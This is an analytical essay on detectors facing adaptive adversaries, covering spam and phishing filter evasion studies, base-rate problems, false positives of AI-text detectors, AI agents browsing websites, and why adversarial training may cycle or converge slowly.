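*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies how an agent could learn enough about a filter to evade it by sending test messages. The agent starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it lets through. It also has an ideal message, such as the best sales pitch for its product. A message's distance from the ideal is a weighted sum of the changes, so removing the product's name can count for more than removing an ordinary word. The agent wants the closest message to the ideal that the filter lets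 through, or one whose distance is within a set multiple of the closest one's.

For filters that add up weighted features, Lowd and Meek proved that the agent can often do this with a manageable number of tests:

- If features can take any numerical value, the agent can get as close to the lowest cost as it likes. It measures how strongly the filter weights each feature, then changes the one that lowers the score most for its cost.
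- If features are simply present or absent, even finding out which ones matter can be computationally intractable. The agent can still find a message that costs at most twice the minimum, provided every change costs the same.

The second result shows that an agent can evade the filter without knowing most of its rule, and with little more effort than an agent that knows the whole rule.

They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer knew only an easily guessed part of the roughly 290,000 features, a list of either 1,000 or 23,000 English words. In more than half of the successful runs, the cost of its message was within 17% of the minimum, and it never exceeded 1.5 times the minimum. Between 16% and 28% of runs failed at the start because swapping words between the two starting messages never changed the filter's decision.

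The median number of tests ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list, and one run took nearly 6.5 million. Lowd and Meek point out that a spammer with some expertise could manage with far fewer. They also leave open whether the method works against a filter that makes random errors or one that its operator retrains often.

A provider can make testing even harder. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers are meant to block large-scale activity, including repeated testing, and the final decision comes after a delay. A spammer whose post disappears hours later may not know which feature led to its removal, or even whether a detector removed it.

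### Probabilities for the agent's aims

A defender who doesn't know the agent's payoffs can still have an informed opinion about them. Adversarial risk analysis turns that opinion into probabilities and uses them to predict what the agent will do. *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to the spam problem that Dalvi and colleagues had studied.

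When the filter receives a message x′, the sender may have written it that way or disguised some other message x. The filter flags x′ if

B × P(spam) × Σ P(x becomes x′) × P(x | spam) > A × P(legitimate) × P(x′ | legitimate).

Here B is the benefit of catching a spam message instead of passing it, and A is the harm of flagging a legitimate message instead of passing it. The sum runs over every message x that the spammer could have turned into x′. If the defender knew the spammer's payoffs and beliefs exactly, each P(x becomes x′) would be 0 or 1. In adversarial risk analysis it can be anything in between, and the defender estimates it by simulation:

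1. Draw an imaginary spammer at random, with its own gain from passing, loss from being caught, cost of adding a word, appetite for risk and belief about the filter.
2. Work out which change to x would serve that spammer best.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the result is x′.

The spammer's belief about the filter is the hardest part to model. It depends on what the spammer thinks the defender expects, which depends on what the defender thinks the spammer expects, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues stop after one step by centring the spammer's belief on the filter's estimated probability that the message is spam and letting the defender choose how much uncertainty to add.

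They tested the new filter on 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, recording only which of 54 words each email contained. A simulated spammer could add one word per message. When the defender was fairly sure of the spammer's beliefs, the new filter classified 91.9% of the test mail correctly after the attack and missed 17.7% of the spam. An ordinary naive Bayes filter classified 76.1% correctly and missed half the spam. When the spammer could add two words, the ordinary filter missed every spam message in two other collections. The new filter missed 6% of the spam in Ling-Spam and 31% in mail from the company Enron, where it also flagged 13% of legitimate messages.

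The answer depends on the probabilities the defender assumes. In the main test, the spammer's true gains and costs lay exactly at the centre of the defender's distributions, so the defender's estimates were about as accurate as they could be. Naveiro and colleagues also tested spammers who misjudged their chance of being caught. Their filter did better than one that assumed a single exact value for that chance when the spammer's belief was far from the assumed value. It did worse when the belief was close and the defender had allowed for too much uncertainty. They did not test spammers who had very different gains or used tricks that the model left out.

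The website example shows how much the probabilities can matter. Suppose, as in the earlier version, that a medium session does damage of 6, and that the defender thinks it is worth either 2 or almost 3 to the agent. The table gives the rule with the lowest average loss, assuming the agent responds optimally.

| Chance that a medium session is worth almost 3 | Medium visitors flagged | Fast visitors flagged | Average loss | Loss if it is worth almost 3 |
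|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 7.5% | 0 | 49% | 2.5 to 2.8 | about 6.5 |
| 7.5% to 15% | 50% | 75% | 2.8 to 2.95 | about 4.65 |
| above 15% | 67% | 75% | 2.95 | 2.95 |

A defender who puts the chance at 5% flags no medium visitors, and one who puts it at 20% flags two thirds of them. Few defenders could say which figure was right. No row protects against a value that the defender ruled out. If a medium session were worth 4 to the agent, even the rule in the last row would lose 3.95, more than the 3.25 limit that the zero-sum design guarantees. Adversarial risk analysis suits a defender who can base the probabilities on good records of past attacks and check whether small changes in those probabilities alter the rule.

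### What attackers do in practice

Research on worst-case attacks often assumes an agent that knows a network's gradient, which shows how to change an input to raise the loss fastest. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved this technique. They then obtained data from a security company's detector for phishing sites, which are fake web pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a sample of 100 of the remaining pages and found tricks that had been known for decades.

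This evidence could miss successful gradient attacks, because they might produce pages that the detector passes with confidence, and the sample excludes such pages. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions, arguing that outsiders can't inspect or query these detectors. It cites the earlier work rather than new incidents.

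An attacker's effort is also hard to measure. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winners were the last. Both teams relied on their own expertise. In a model that counts only queries, the winners' attack takes less effort, though a criminal who pays for working hours might prefer the third-placed team's attack.

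More recent field data also show mostly simple evasion methods. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested detectors that compare a page's appearance with that of well-known brands. They used 451,000 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023 and reviewed 6,000 that detectors had missed. For Phishpedia, which recognises logos, 74% of the misses involved a visible difference, such as a missing logo or a new background. In 19% of its misses the logo was outdated, which may not have been an attempt at evasion.

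Ji and colleagues suspect more deliberate evasion in some of the other misses, where the logo looked right but scored below the detector's threshold. Most of these scored between 0.6 and Phishpedia's threshold of 0.83. This alone is weak evidence, because any page the detector misses at this stage must score below the threshold. A cluster of pages just below 0.83, with unusually few just above it, would be a better sign that attackers had tuned their logos.

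Attackers can adapt carefully without knowing a detector's exact rule. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) studied 5,181 malicious emails that passed every filter at five companies between January and October 2024 and that employees then reported. About half contained no link or other web content and typically tried to start a conversation that would lead to fraud. Another 1,551 led to a working fake login page, and 73% of those pages imitated one of the companies' own login pages.

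Many filters distrust newly registered web addresses, and these attackers had prepared for that. The median address was about 24 days old when the email arrived, whereas a 2009 study had found that spam usually went out around the time a phishing site appeared. Several security firms treat an address as new for 90 days, though, and only about a fifth of these addresses were older than that. The attackers evidently didn't need to wait long enough to pass this strictest test, since all of the emails got through.

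Some of the phishing pages also used bot detectors to hide their contents from automated security scanners. Here the attacker runs the detector, and the security company has to pass as an ordinary visitor. Boulila and colleagues had to build a crawler that moved the mouse and connected through a mobile phone network to see the pages.

### Many agents with different aims

The companies in that study received over 60 million emails a month. Their filters blocked about 10 million, most of which the researchers didn't see, and employees reported about 500 malicious ones that got through. These figures don't include attacks that nobody noticed, but they are consistent with a population of many crude senders, whose mail is blocked, and a few careful ones, whose mail gets through. A study would therefore describe a different group of senders depending on whether it used blocked or reported mail.

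Economics helps to explain the difference. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, ask why most internet users escape harm each year although many have weak defences. An attacker who targets millions of people has to make a profit on average, so it may not be worth trying everything to find each user's weakest point, as the usual analysis assumes attackers do. The name of someone's dog may open an occasional bank account, but finding a million dogs' names would cost far more than it brought in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each name costs 1 to find and one in 1,000 opens an account worth 500. The attacker then spends an average of 1,000 for every 500 gained.

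A minimax model that assumes the most harmful attack on every user therefore overstates the threat from mass attackers. This argument assumes that attackers can't tell in advance which users are worth attacking, and that each attempt will continue to require a lot of effort. A program that collected personal details automatically would weaken the argument.

Other attackers choose their victims. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of users from attacks that require work on each user. The first kind reaches vastly more people, so an attacker who targets individuals has to find victims of above-average value. This is possible only if the value is visible from outside and concentrated in a few people. An employee's access to company systems may meet both conditions, which would help explain the imitation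 login pages.

When such different attackers face the same detector, the worst case for one can be irrelevant to another. Suppose some of the website's agents test stolen passwords instead of copying prices. They gain 1 at the slow rate, 2 at the medium rate and 8 at the fast rate, and the website loses the same amounts. The minimax rule for password testers alone flags fast visitors 75% of the time, while the rule for price copiers alone flags them 50% of the time. The table gives the website's loss under each rule when every agent picks its own best speed.

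| Share of agents testing passwords | Loss if the detector flags 50% of fast visitors | Loss if it flags 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| 5% | 2.60 | 2.75 |
| 12.5% | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 30% | 3.10 | 2.75 |
| 100% | 4.50 | 2.75 |

The stricter rule guarantees a loss of at most 2.75 for any mixture. But when the share is below 12.5%, its extra false alarms outweigh the harm it prevents. A defender who knows the share can choose the better column and doesn't have to assume that all agents want the same thing.

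Measuring the share of password testers is difficult because the detector affects which agents the defender sees. Under the 50% rule, password testers always go fast, while price copiers gain as much at the medium rate as at the fast one, and the detector never flags anyone at the medium rate. If all the copiers stay at the medium rate, every agent the detector catches is a password tester, even if testers make up only 5% of agents. A defender who estimated the share from the agents it caught would adopt the stricter rule and lose 0.15 more per agent visit. To avoid this, the defender would have to investigate a random sample of the visitors it lets through as well as those it flags.

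## The assumption that legitimate users stay the same

In the minimax model, the detector and the agent have choices and payoffs, but legitimate users don't. On the example website, legitimate users appear only as three fixed shares (72% slow, 18% medium, 10% fast). They can't change speed, complain or leave, and harm to them counts only as far as the defender includes it in its own loss. Yet the limit of 2.5 on the detector's loss depends on those shares as much as on the agent's options, because part of the loss comes from false alarms.

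### Base rates

Legitimate users usually far outnumber agents, so a detector with a low false positive rate can still produce more false alarms than correct ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) gives the example of a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. It assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so one record in 50,000 comes from an intruder. If the detector flags all of those records and only one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% of its alarms are real. If it flags one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real even with perfect detection, and Axelsson expected that nobody would respond to them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*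 describes the dilemma this creates for operators, since acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

The website has the same problem. At equilibrium, the detector flags 5% of legitimate users and 12.5% of agents. Ten legitimate users arrive for every agent, so four in five flags fall on legitimate users.

Axelsson's intruders behave the same way whatever the detector does, so the rarer they are, the smaller the share of alarms that are real. At the website's equilibrium, that share stays at one in five. Flagging a fast visitor saves 4 if the visitor is an agent and loses 1 otherwise, so the detector would flag all fast visitors if more than a fifth of them were agents, and none if fewer were. If there were twenty users for every agent instead of ten, the agent would go fast half the time at equilibrium instead of a quarter, which keeps the share at a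 fifth. The best rule flags nobody only when agents make up less than one visitor in 41.

Neither accuracy nor the false negative rate shows that the agent's gain is halved. The table compares three rules, each with the agent's response to it. For the middle rule, that response is the agent's equilibrium mix.

| Rule | Visits labelled correctly | Agent's gain | Detector's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
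| flag nobody | 91% | 4 | 4 |
| flag half of fast visitors | 87.5% | 2 | 2.5 |
| flag all fast visitors | 82% | 2 | 3 |

Doing nothing is the most accurate of the three and has the largest loss. Axelsson's warning still applies wherever a person has to act on each alarm.

### When legitimate users speed up

Suppose some slow users become fast, perhaps because they install a browser extension that loads pages in advance. The agent has the same options as before, but flagging fast visitors now causes more false alarms.

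| Share of legitimate users who are fast | False positive rate if the detector flags half of fast visitors | Loss under that rule | Loss under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 15% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 40% | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 25% | 4.5 | 4 (flag nobody) |

When 30% of legitimate users are fast, flagging half of fast visitors is still the best rule, but the defender's loss is 3.5 instead of 2.5. The rule always reduces the loss from the agent by 2, while its false alarms add 5 times the share of legitimate users who are fast. These effects cancel out at a share of 40%. Above that, the best rule is to flag nobody, and the defender loses 4, the same as with no detector.

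A defender can easily mistake this change for an attack. If the fast share of legitimate users rises from 10% to 30%, fast visits go from about 11% of all traffic to about 30%. A defender who assumed that legitimate users never change would conclude that the extra fast visitors were agents and might start flagging every fast visitor. The agent would then go at the medium rate and gain 2. False alarms would add 3 to the defender's loss, for a total of 5, which is more than the defender would lose with no detector. Random checks like those needed to measure the mix of agents would also reveal this mistake.

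### Users who respond to the rule

Legitimate users may also change because of the detector. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this in a setting like the loan applications mentioned earlier. One player, the Jury, publishes a rule. The other, the Contestant, wants the rule to accept it and can then change its features at some cost. The Jury wants each decision to match what the Contestant deserved before the change. In the paper's example, a school prefers children from homes with many books, because this predicts success in school, and parents respond by filling an attic with books nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues find zero-sum games a poor fit for such cases because both sides often want the same outcome, such as a good student getting into a good college.

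In their model, acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a person makes a change only if it costs less than 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school wants to admit pupils who would score above 60 without coaching, and that coaching costs 0.1 per extra point. If the pass mark is 60, coaching is worthwhile even for pupils who start at 41, so the school admits some it doesn't want. If it raises the mark to 80, only pupils who start above 60 will get in, and every decision is correct. But every qualified pupil who starts below 80 must then pay for coaching, and one who starts just above 60 pays almost as much as admission is worth. The Jury's payoff counts only correct decisions, so it leaves out what honest applicants spend.

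Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their estimate of how hard gaming was turned out to be quite inaccurate. The spammers are the ones who adapt in that test, so it doesn't measure the burden on honest users.

On the website, suppose that a fast user loses 0.3 by slowing down to the medium rate, compared with 1 from a false alarm. Against a detector that flags half of fast visitors, every fast user prefers to slow down. The detector then records no false alarms, and its loss falls from 2.5 to 2. Users lose 0.3 per agent visit, which the false alarm count leaves out, but the total of 2.3 is still better than 2.5. However, a defender who sees no false alarms has no reason not to flag every fast visitor, and users would then slow down even if they lost 0.9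 each by doing so. The false positive rate would still be zero, even though users would be almost as badly off as if the detector had flagged them all.

An honest writer can avoid a false alarm by using the software whose output the detector is supposed to identify. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment on essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Detectors labelled more than half of the essays as AI-generated. They flagged significantly fewer after ChatGPT reworked the vocabulary to sound more like a native speaker's.

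### Human language that moves towards machine text

People may also start to behave more like the agent without meaning to. A detector that looks for words language models overuse will produce more false alarms if people start using those words too.

Unscripted speech is the best place to look for changes in how people themselves use language, because a speaker isn't pasting in a model's output. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) used 1,407,131 podcast episodes. It estimated how common each word that ChatGPT favours would have been without ChatGPT, by combining other words whose frequency had followed the same path before its release. It reports a measurable influence on speech. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in such words in unscripted English, smaller than the sharp rise in writing. But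 many of them were already becoming more common before 2022, so language models may have amplified a trend that they didn't start, and the paper doesn't claim to have settled the cause.

*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) provides some evidence against a strong effect on users' style. In real ChatGPT conversations, people adapted their style to the model about as much as they would to another person, while the model adapted to them far more. Ordinary adaptation could still add up because so many people talk to the same few models.

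Written text has changed more, but it's harder to tell whether people or models caused the change. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) found that essays in an online course became longer and less varied in vocabulary after ChatGPT's release, and *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that variation in the complexity of online writing dropped sharply. Both studies probably include a lot of text that models wrote or polished, which a detector meant to catch such text should flag. The changes cause false alarms only if people now write this way unaided, and the study of course essays leaves that question open.

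Even a small drift would matter for detectors that rely on one feature. In the earlier example of a phrase found in 60% of human texts and 50% of generated ones, if the human figure fell to 55%, the detector would need roughly four times as many texts, even though the generator hadn't changed.

### Software that acts for a user

A legitimate customer can behave like a bot, for example by sending a program to buy concert tickets. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives this example, along with a visually impaired person who uses a screen reader and a company that routes its employees' traffic through a proxy. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and sells them bot detection, concludes: "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, also from Cloudflare, reports single sessions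 that pass from a person to an agent and back, so neither "human" nor "bot" is the right label for them. A shopper might, for instance, browse a store and leave the checkout to an assistant.

These users could push the fast share up quickly. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on the company's network is now automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. That total includes crawlers and attackers, so it doesn't show how many legitimate users have switched to agents. In November 2026 Cloudflare set out its position in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), which Rijo (2026) summarises in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots run on remote computers, so a website sees the agent and not the customer. A site could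 once block such intermediaries and ask people to visit directly. Cloudflare argues that this stops working when most traffic comes from agents, but gives no date for that. On the example website, the equivalent point comes when 40% of legitimate users are fast.

One response is to let agents identify themselves. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working group on this. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft by Meunier and Major (2026), describes how an automated program can sign its requests cryptographically so that a website can check the signature against a published key. Cloudflare says that OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service already sign requests from their platforms, and it has created a category of "signed agents" for bots that individual users direct. *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins,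 2026) reported in June that browser makers are also working with Cloudflare on a protocol to verify legitimate people and agents.

The charter of the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* group excludes two problems that matter for detection: verifying the person behind an agent, and telling bots that don't sign their requests from visitors who aren't bots.

Both exclusions matter on the example website. Suppose half of legitimate users are now fast, so the best rule without signatures is to flag nobody, for a loss of 4. If four fifths of those fast users come through signed agents, only 10% of legitimate users are fast and unsigned. The detector can then pass every signed visit and flag half of the unsigned fast ones, which brings the loss back to 2.5. But this works only if the price-copying program can't get a signature. If its owner can ask a signed shopping agent to copy the price list at full speed,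 the owner gains 4 and false alarms add 0.5, for a loss of 4.5. The signature proves which company's agent is visiting, but not what the customer is using it for. Cloudflare's position paper addresses this gap with a coalition to develop standards for agents that act for users. Rijo also describes a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against one abusive account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent.

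US courts have considered who is visiting a website when an agent acts for a customer. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that the judge found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the order and then threw it out on August 4. It held that the assistant is a tool and that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). In September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

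The ruling is narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court decided a new question on the facts presented. Rijo explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) that Comet runs on the customer's own machine and that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The agents in Cloudflare's paper run elsewhere, so a court could treat them differently. The case also goes back to the district court, and Amazon can still set terms of service for its own site.

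Many site operators and standards writers have therefore moved on from asking whether a visitor is human. Asking whether it is authorised only partly replaces that question, because the customer and the website can disagree. Perplexity's users had authorised the assistant, for example, but Amazon had refused it. A minimax model has to classify such a visitor either as an evading agent, in which case blocking it counts as a success, or as a legitimate user, in which case blocking it counts as a false alarm. The mathematics doesn't determine which classification is right. Detection also remains necessary for every visitor that doesn't identify itself.

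Requiring proof of identity creates its own false alarms. Cloudflare warns that if websites start demanding a certificate from the device's manufacturer, they will shut out people with older devices, and if they demand an Apple or Google account, they will shut out people who use other platforms.

### Who receives the false alarms

A detector can treat users very unequally even when its average false positive rate is low. The website's rate is 5% overall, but it is 50% for fast users and zero for everyone else. If speed is a habit, the same people are flagged repeatedly, and each has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in five visits.

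The main concern with detectors of AI-written text has been people who write in a second language. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to a professional editing service. They treat the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 as written without AI, so every flag on those counts as a false positive. They also tested the versions that human editors had corrected. The table shows five of the detectors.

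| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

These rates don't measure bias against non-native writers, because there was no comparison group of native speakers and a detector that flags every manuscript is useless here for any author. One of the researchers works for the editing service. The effect of editing is better evidence, because the author and content stayed the same. Correcting the English made one detector flag more honest manuscripts and another flag fewer, so a writer who wanted to avoid suspicion couldn't know whether an editor would help.

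In the 2023 experiment with TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged more than half of those essays but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. The two groups of writers differed in more than their first language, but simplifying the vocabulary in the eighth-graders' essays significantly increased the number of flags, which suggests that limited vocabulary was part of the cause.

Differences can be much smaller. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested reports that detectors disproportionately flag autistic writers. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through OpenAI's 2019 detector of GPT-2 text, which flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut posts to the same length, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is statistically significant, but they inferred who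 was autistic from the forum, and results for a GPT-2 detector may not carry over to current products.

Detector error rates don't measure the whole burden either, since people decide what to do with a flag and can suspect someone without one. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. The survey results don't show how much of this was due to software and how much to teachers' suspicions.

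A defender can limit unequal treatment by adding a constraint to the minimax problem. Suppose the website flags no group of users more than 20% of the time. It then flags 20% of fast visitors, the agent goes fast and gains 3.2, and false alarms add 0.2 to the defender's loss. Reducing a fast user's risk of being flagged from 50% to 20% therefore raises the defender's loss from 2.5 to 3.4 per agent visit.

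## Whether the solution can be computed

Even if the model of the contest is right, the defender still has to find the minimax rule. This is easy for the website, but a detector with millions of adjustable weights has to be trained, and the training may never converge.

### Problems with reliable methods

Known methods solve the linear program for a finite zero-sum game in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the table. But the table gets large, since 30 possible behaviours allow over a billion rules.

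But the defender only has to choose a flagging probability for each behaviour, as in the website's solution. With a, b and c for slow, medium and fast visitors, and g for the cap on the agent's average gain, the problem is to

minimise g + 7.2a + 1.8b + c, subject to g ≥ 1 − a, g ≥ 2(1 − b) and g ≥ 4(1 − c).

The answer is g = 2 and c = 0.5, with a and b at zero, as before. This version has four unknowns, and with 30 behaviours it would have 31.

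Dritsoula and colleagues give an algorithm for their own game, in which threshold rules are enough. It finds every equilibrium and can run faster than a general linear program. The agent's list of strategies also shrinks when the reward depends only on the number of attacks on each server, because their order doesn't matter. For example, an intruder who can attack one of three servers or do nothing at each of 20 steps has about 1.1 trillion possible sequences, but only 1,771 combinations of attack counts.

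None of this helps when an email can take 2^1000 forms. The defender then usually describes the rule by parameters, such as the weights of a filter, and searches over those. The difficulty of the search depends on the shape of the loss. A convex function curves upwards like a bowl, and a concave one curves downwards like a dome (a linear function counts as both). If the loss is convex in the detector's parameters whatever the agent does, and concave in the agent's choices whatever the detector does, then any pair of choices that neither side can improve by a small step solves the whole problem. The loss always has this form when both sides use mixed strategies in a finite game, because the average loss is linear in each side's probabilities.

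*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) summarises what known methods achieve. If the loss is convex for the detector and concave for the agent (the convex-concave case), the number of loss evaluations grows polynomially with the number of parameters and the number of correct digits. If the loss is concave for the agent but not convex for the detector, the best solution may be infeasible to compute, but finding a local one is still feasible. The loss of a neural network usually has neither property.

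### Retraining on the latest attack

An obvious way to train a detector is to collect the latest attacks, find the rule that does best against them, and repeat when the attacks change. On the website, this process cycles.

| Event | Rule | Agent's rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent replies | flag fast | medium | 3 |
| detector retrains | flag medium | medium | 1.8 |
| agent replies | flag medium | fast | 5.8 |
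| detector retrains | flag fast | fast | 1 |

The detector's loss after each reply by the agent alternates between 3 and 5.8, averaging 4.4. This is worse than the equilibrium rule, which loses 2.5, and worse than having no detector, which loses 4. A defender who measured the loss straight after each update would find an average of 1.4, because each update is the best possible response to the traffic just seen. Retraining beats the equilibrium rule only if the agent takes at least 1.7 times as long to respond as the detector does.

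Balcan and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen to a linear classifier. In the earlier example, a feature averages 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, and an attacker can shift it by up to 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the strongest attack moves each class 0.02 towards the other. The averages become −0.01 and 0.01, so a classifier trained on the attacked data learns a negative weight. The strongest attack on a negative weight moves the original averages apart, to 0.03 and −0.03, so the next classifier learns a positive weight again.

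This happens to every feature that the attacker can shift by more than its average. The equilibrium requires these features to have a weight of zero, which would end the cycle. But if there are enough of them, together they predict the class well, so each new classifier relies on them again. Balcan and colleagues prove that in this case, with a strong enough penalty on large weights, the weights never converge.

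They tested this on artificial data with 2,000 weak features of this kind and one reliable feature that gave the right answer 70% of the time. The alternating method produced a classifier that was always right on unaltered data and never provably right under attack. They also solved the minimax problem directly, by putting the simple formula for the strongest attack on a linear classifier into the objective and minimising it. One unit of weight on a weak feature then adds 0.01 to the average score for the correct class, but the attack subtracts 0.02, so the weight shrinks towards zero. The resulting classifier was right 70% of the time with or without an attack.

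On real images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, the directly trained classifier reached about 80% accuracy under attack after ten rounds, and the one trained by alternation reached about 20%. When the classifier took only one small training step per round, the two methods did about equally well, and each extra step lowered the alternating method's accuracy by roughly ten points. The theorem assumes that each side finds its best response every round, but neural networks normally learn in small steps, so it doesn't prove that their training must cycle. The direct method can't be used on neural networks, because nobody has a formula for the strongest attack on one.

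### Averaging over past attacks

A better procedure is to respond to everything the other side has done so far. In the cycle above, the agent's replies were half medium and half fast. The best rule against that history is to flag only fast visitors.

In fictitious play, each side repeatedly responds to the other's average behaviour. Brown proposed it around 1950, and Robinson proved in 1951 that it converges in zero-sum games, according to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026). Suppose the website starts with no rule and the agent starts at the fast rate. After 61 rounds, the detector has flagged fast visitors in 70% of rounds, and a detector that flagged them with that probability would lose at most 2.70. After 901 rounds, the share is 56% and the maximum loss is 2.56. The detector never flags medium visitors.

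The average approaches the equilibrium, but the latest rule keeps switching between flagging all fast visitors and flagging nobody, in longer and longer phases. A defender who deployed only the latest rule would lose 3 or 4 once the agent responded.

Convergence can also be very slow. In the website run, it took about fifteen times as many rounds to reduce the excess over 2.5 to about a quarter. This fits Karlin's 1959 conjecture that the error after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved the conjecture with a game in which each side has ten options and the error shrinks only as fast as 1/∛t, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds instead of four. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that the exponent, one third in Wang's game, can be arbitrarily small. A defender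 who can write down the table should therefore solve the linear program instead.

Other averaging methods aim for low regret. A player's regret is its average loss minus the average loss of the best single choice against the moves the other side actually made. In the retraining cycle, the detector loses 4.4 on average after the agent's replies. Always flagging fast visitors would have lost 2 against the same replies, so the detector's regret is 2.4. Suppose instead that both sides have regret of at most r over many rounds. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of their strategies and V the value of the game.

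- The detector's average loss is at most r above the loss of its best choice against ȳ, which is at most V. So its average loss is at most V + r.
- The agent's average gain is at most r below the most it could have gained against x̄. So no agent can force a loss of more than V + 2r on a detector that uses x̄.

The first inequality doesn't depend on the agent's regret, so it protects a detector that keeps learning, however the agent behaves. But the detector has to estimate how well the rules it didn't use would have done, which requires finding some of the agents it let through.

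Averaging has limits even with that knowledge. Balcan and colleagues cite a 2018 result that the strategies themselves can keep cycling when both sides use a common family of low-regret methods. The second inequality also requires the average strategy's loss to be no higher than the average of the losses. Mixed strategies satisfy this, but averaging the weights of two good neural networks may produce a bad one. A defender would instead have to keep many trained networks and draw one at random for each visit. Finding a good response in each round could also be intractable. Outside zero-sum games, fictitious play converges in some classes of game and fails to converge in others.

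### A loss that stands in for errors

Training can also go wrong because the two sides compete over a surrogate loss instead of the number of errors. The usual surrogate for neural networks is cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

A surrogate, suitably scaled, is never lower than the error it replaces. For the defender this works well, because pushing down an upper limit on the errors also limits the errors. Robey and colleagues point out that it doesn't work for the attacker, since raising an upper limit needn't raise the thing below it. Suppose a network has ten classes and an attacker is choosing between two changes to an image:

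| | Probability of the correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Result | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change A | 11% | 10% | correct | 2.21 |
| Change B | 49% | 51% | error | 0.71 |

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy picks A and causes no error. The defender then trains on A, and testing with the same attack overstates the network's robustness.

The surrogate, cross-entropy, still gives a limited guarantee about errors, although Robey and colleagues conclude that it removes all of them. The network can misclassify an image only if it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, and cross-entropy is then at least 0.69. So if the true maximum over all permitted changes to an image is below 0.69, none of those changes causes an error. The guarantee doesn't cover images where attacks succeed, which were more than half of the test images for the networks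 in the paper's main comparison.

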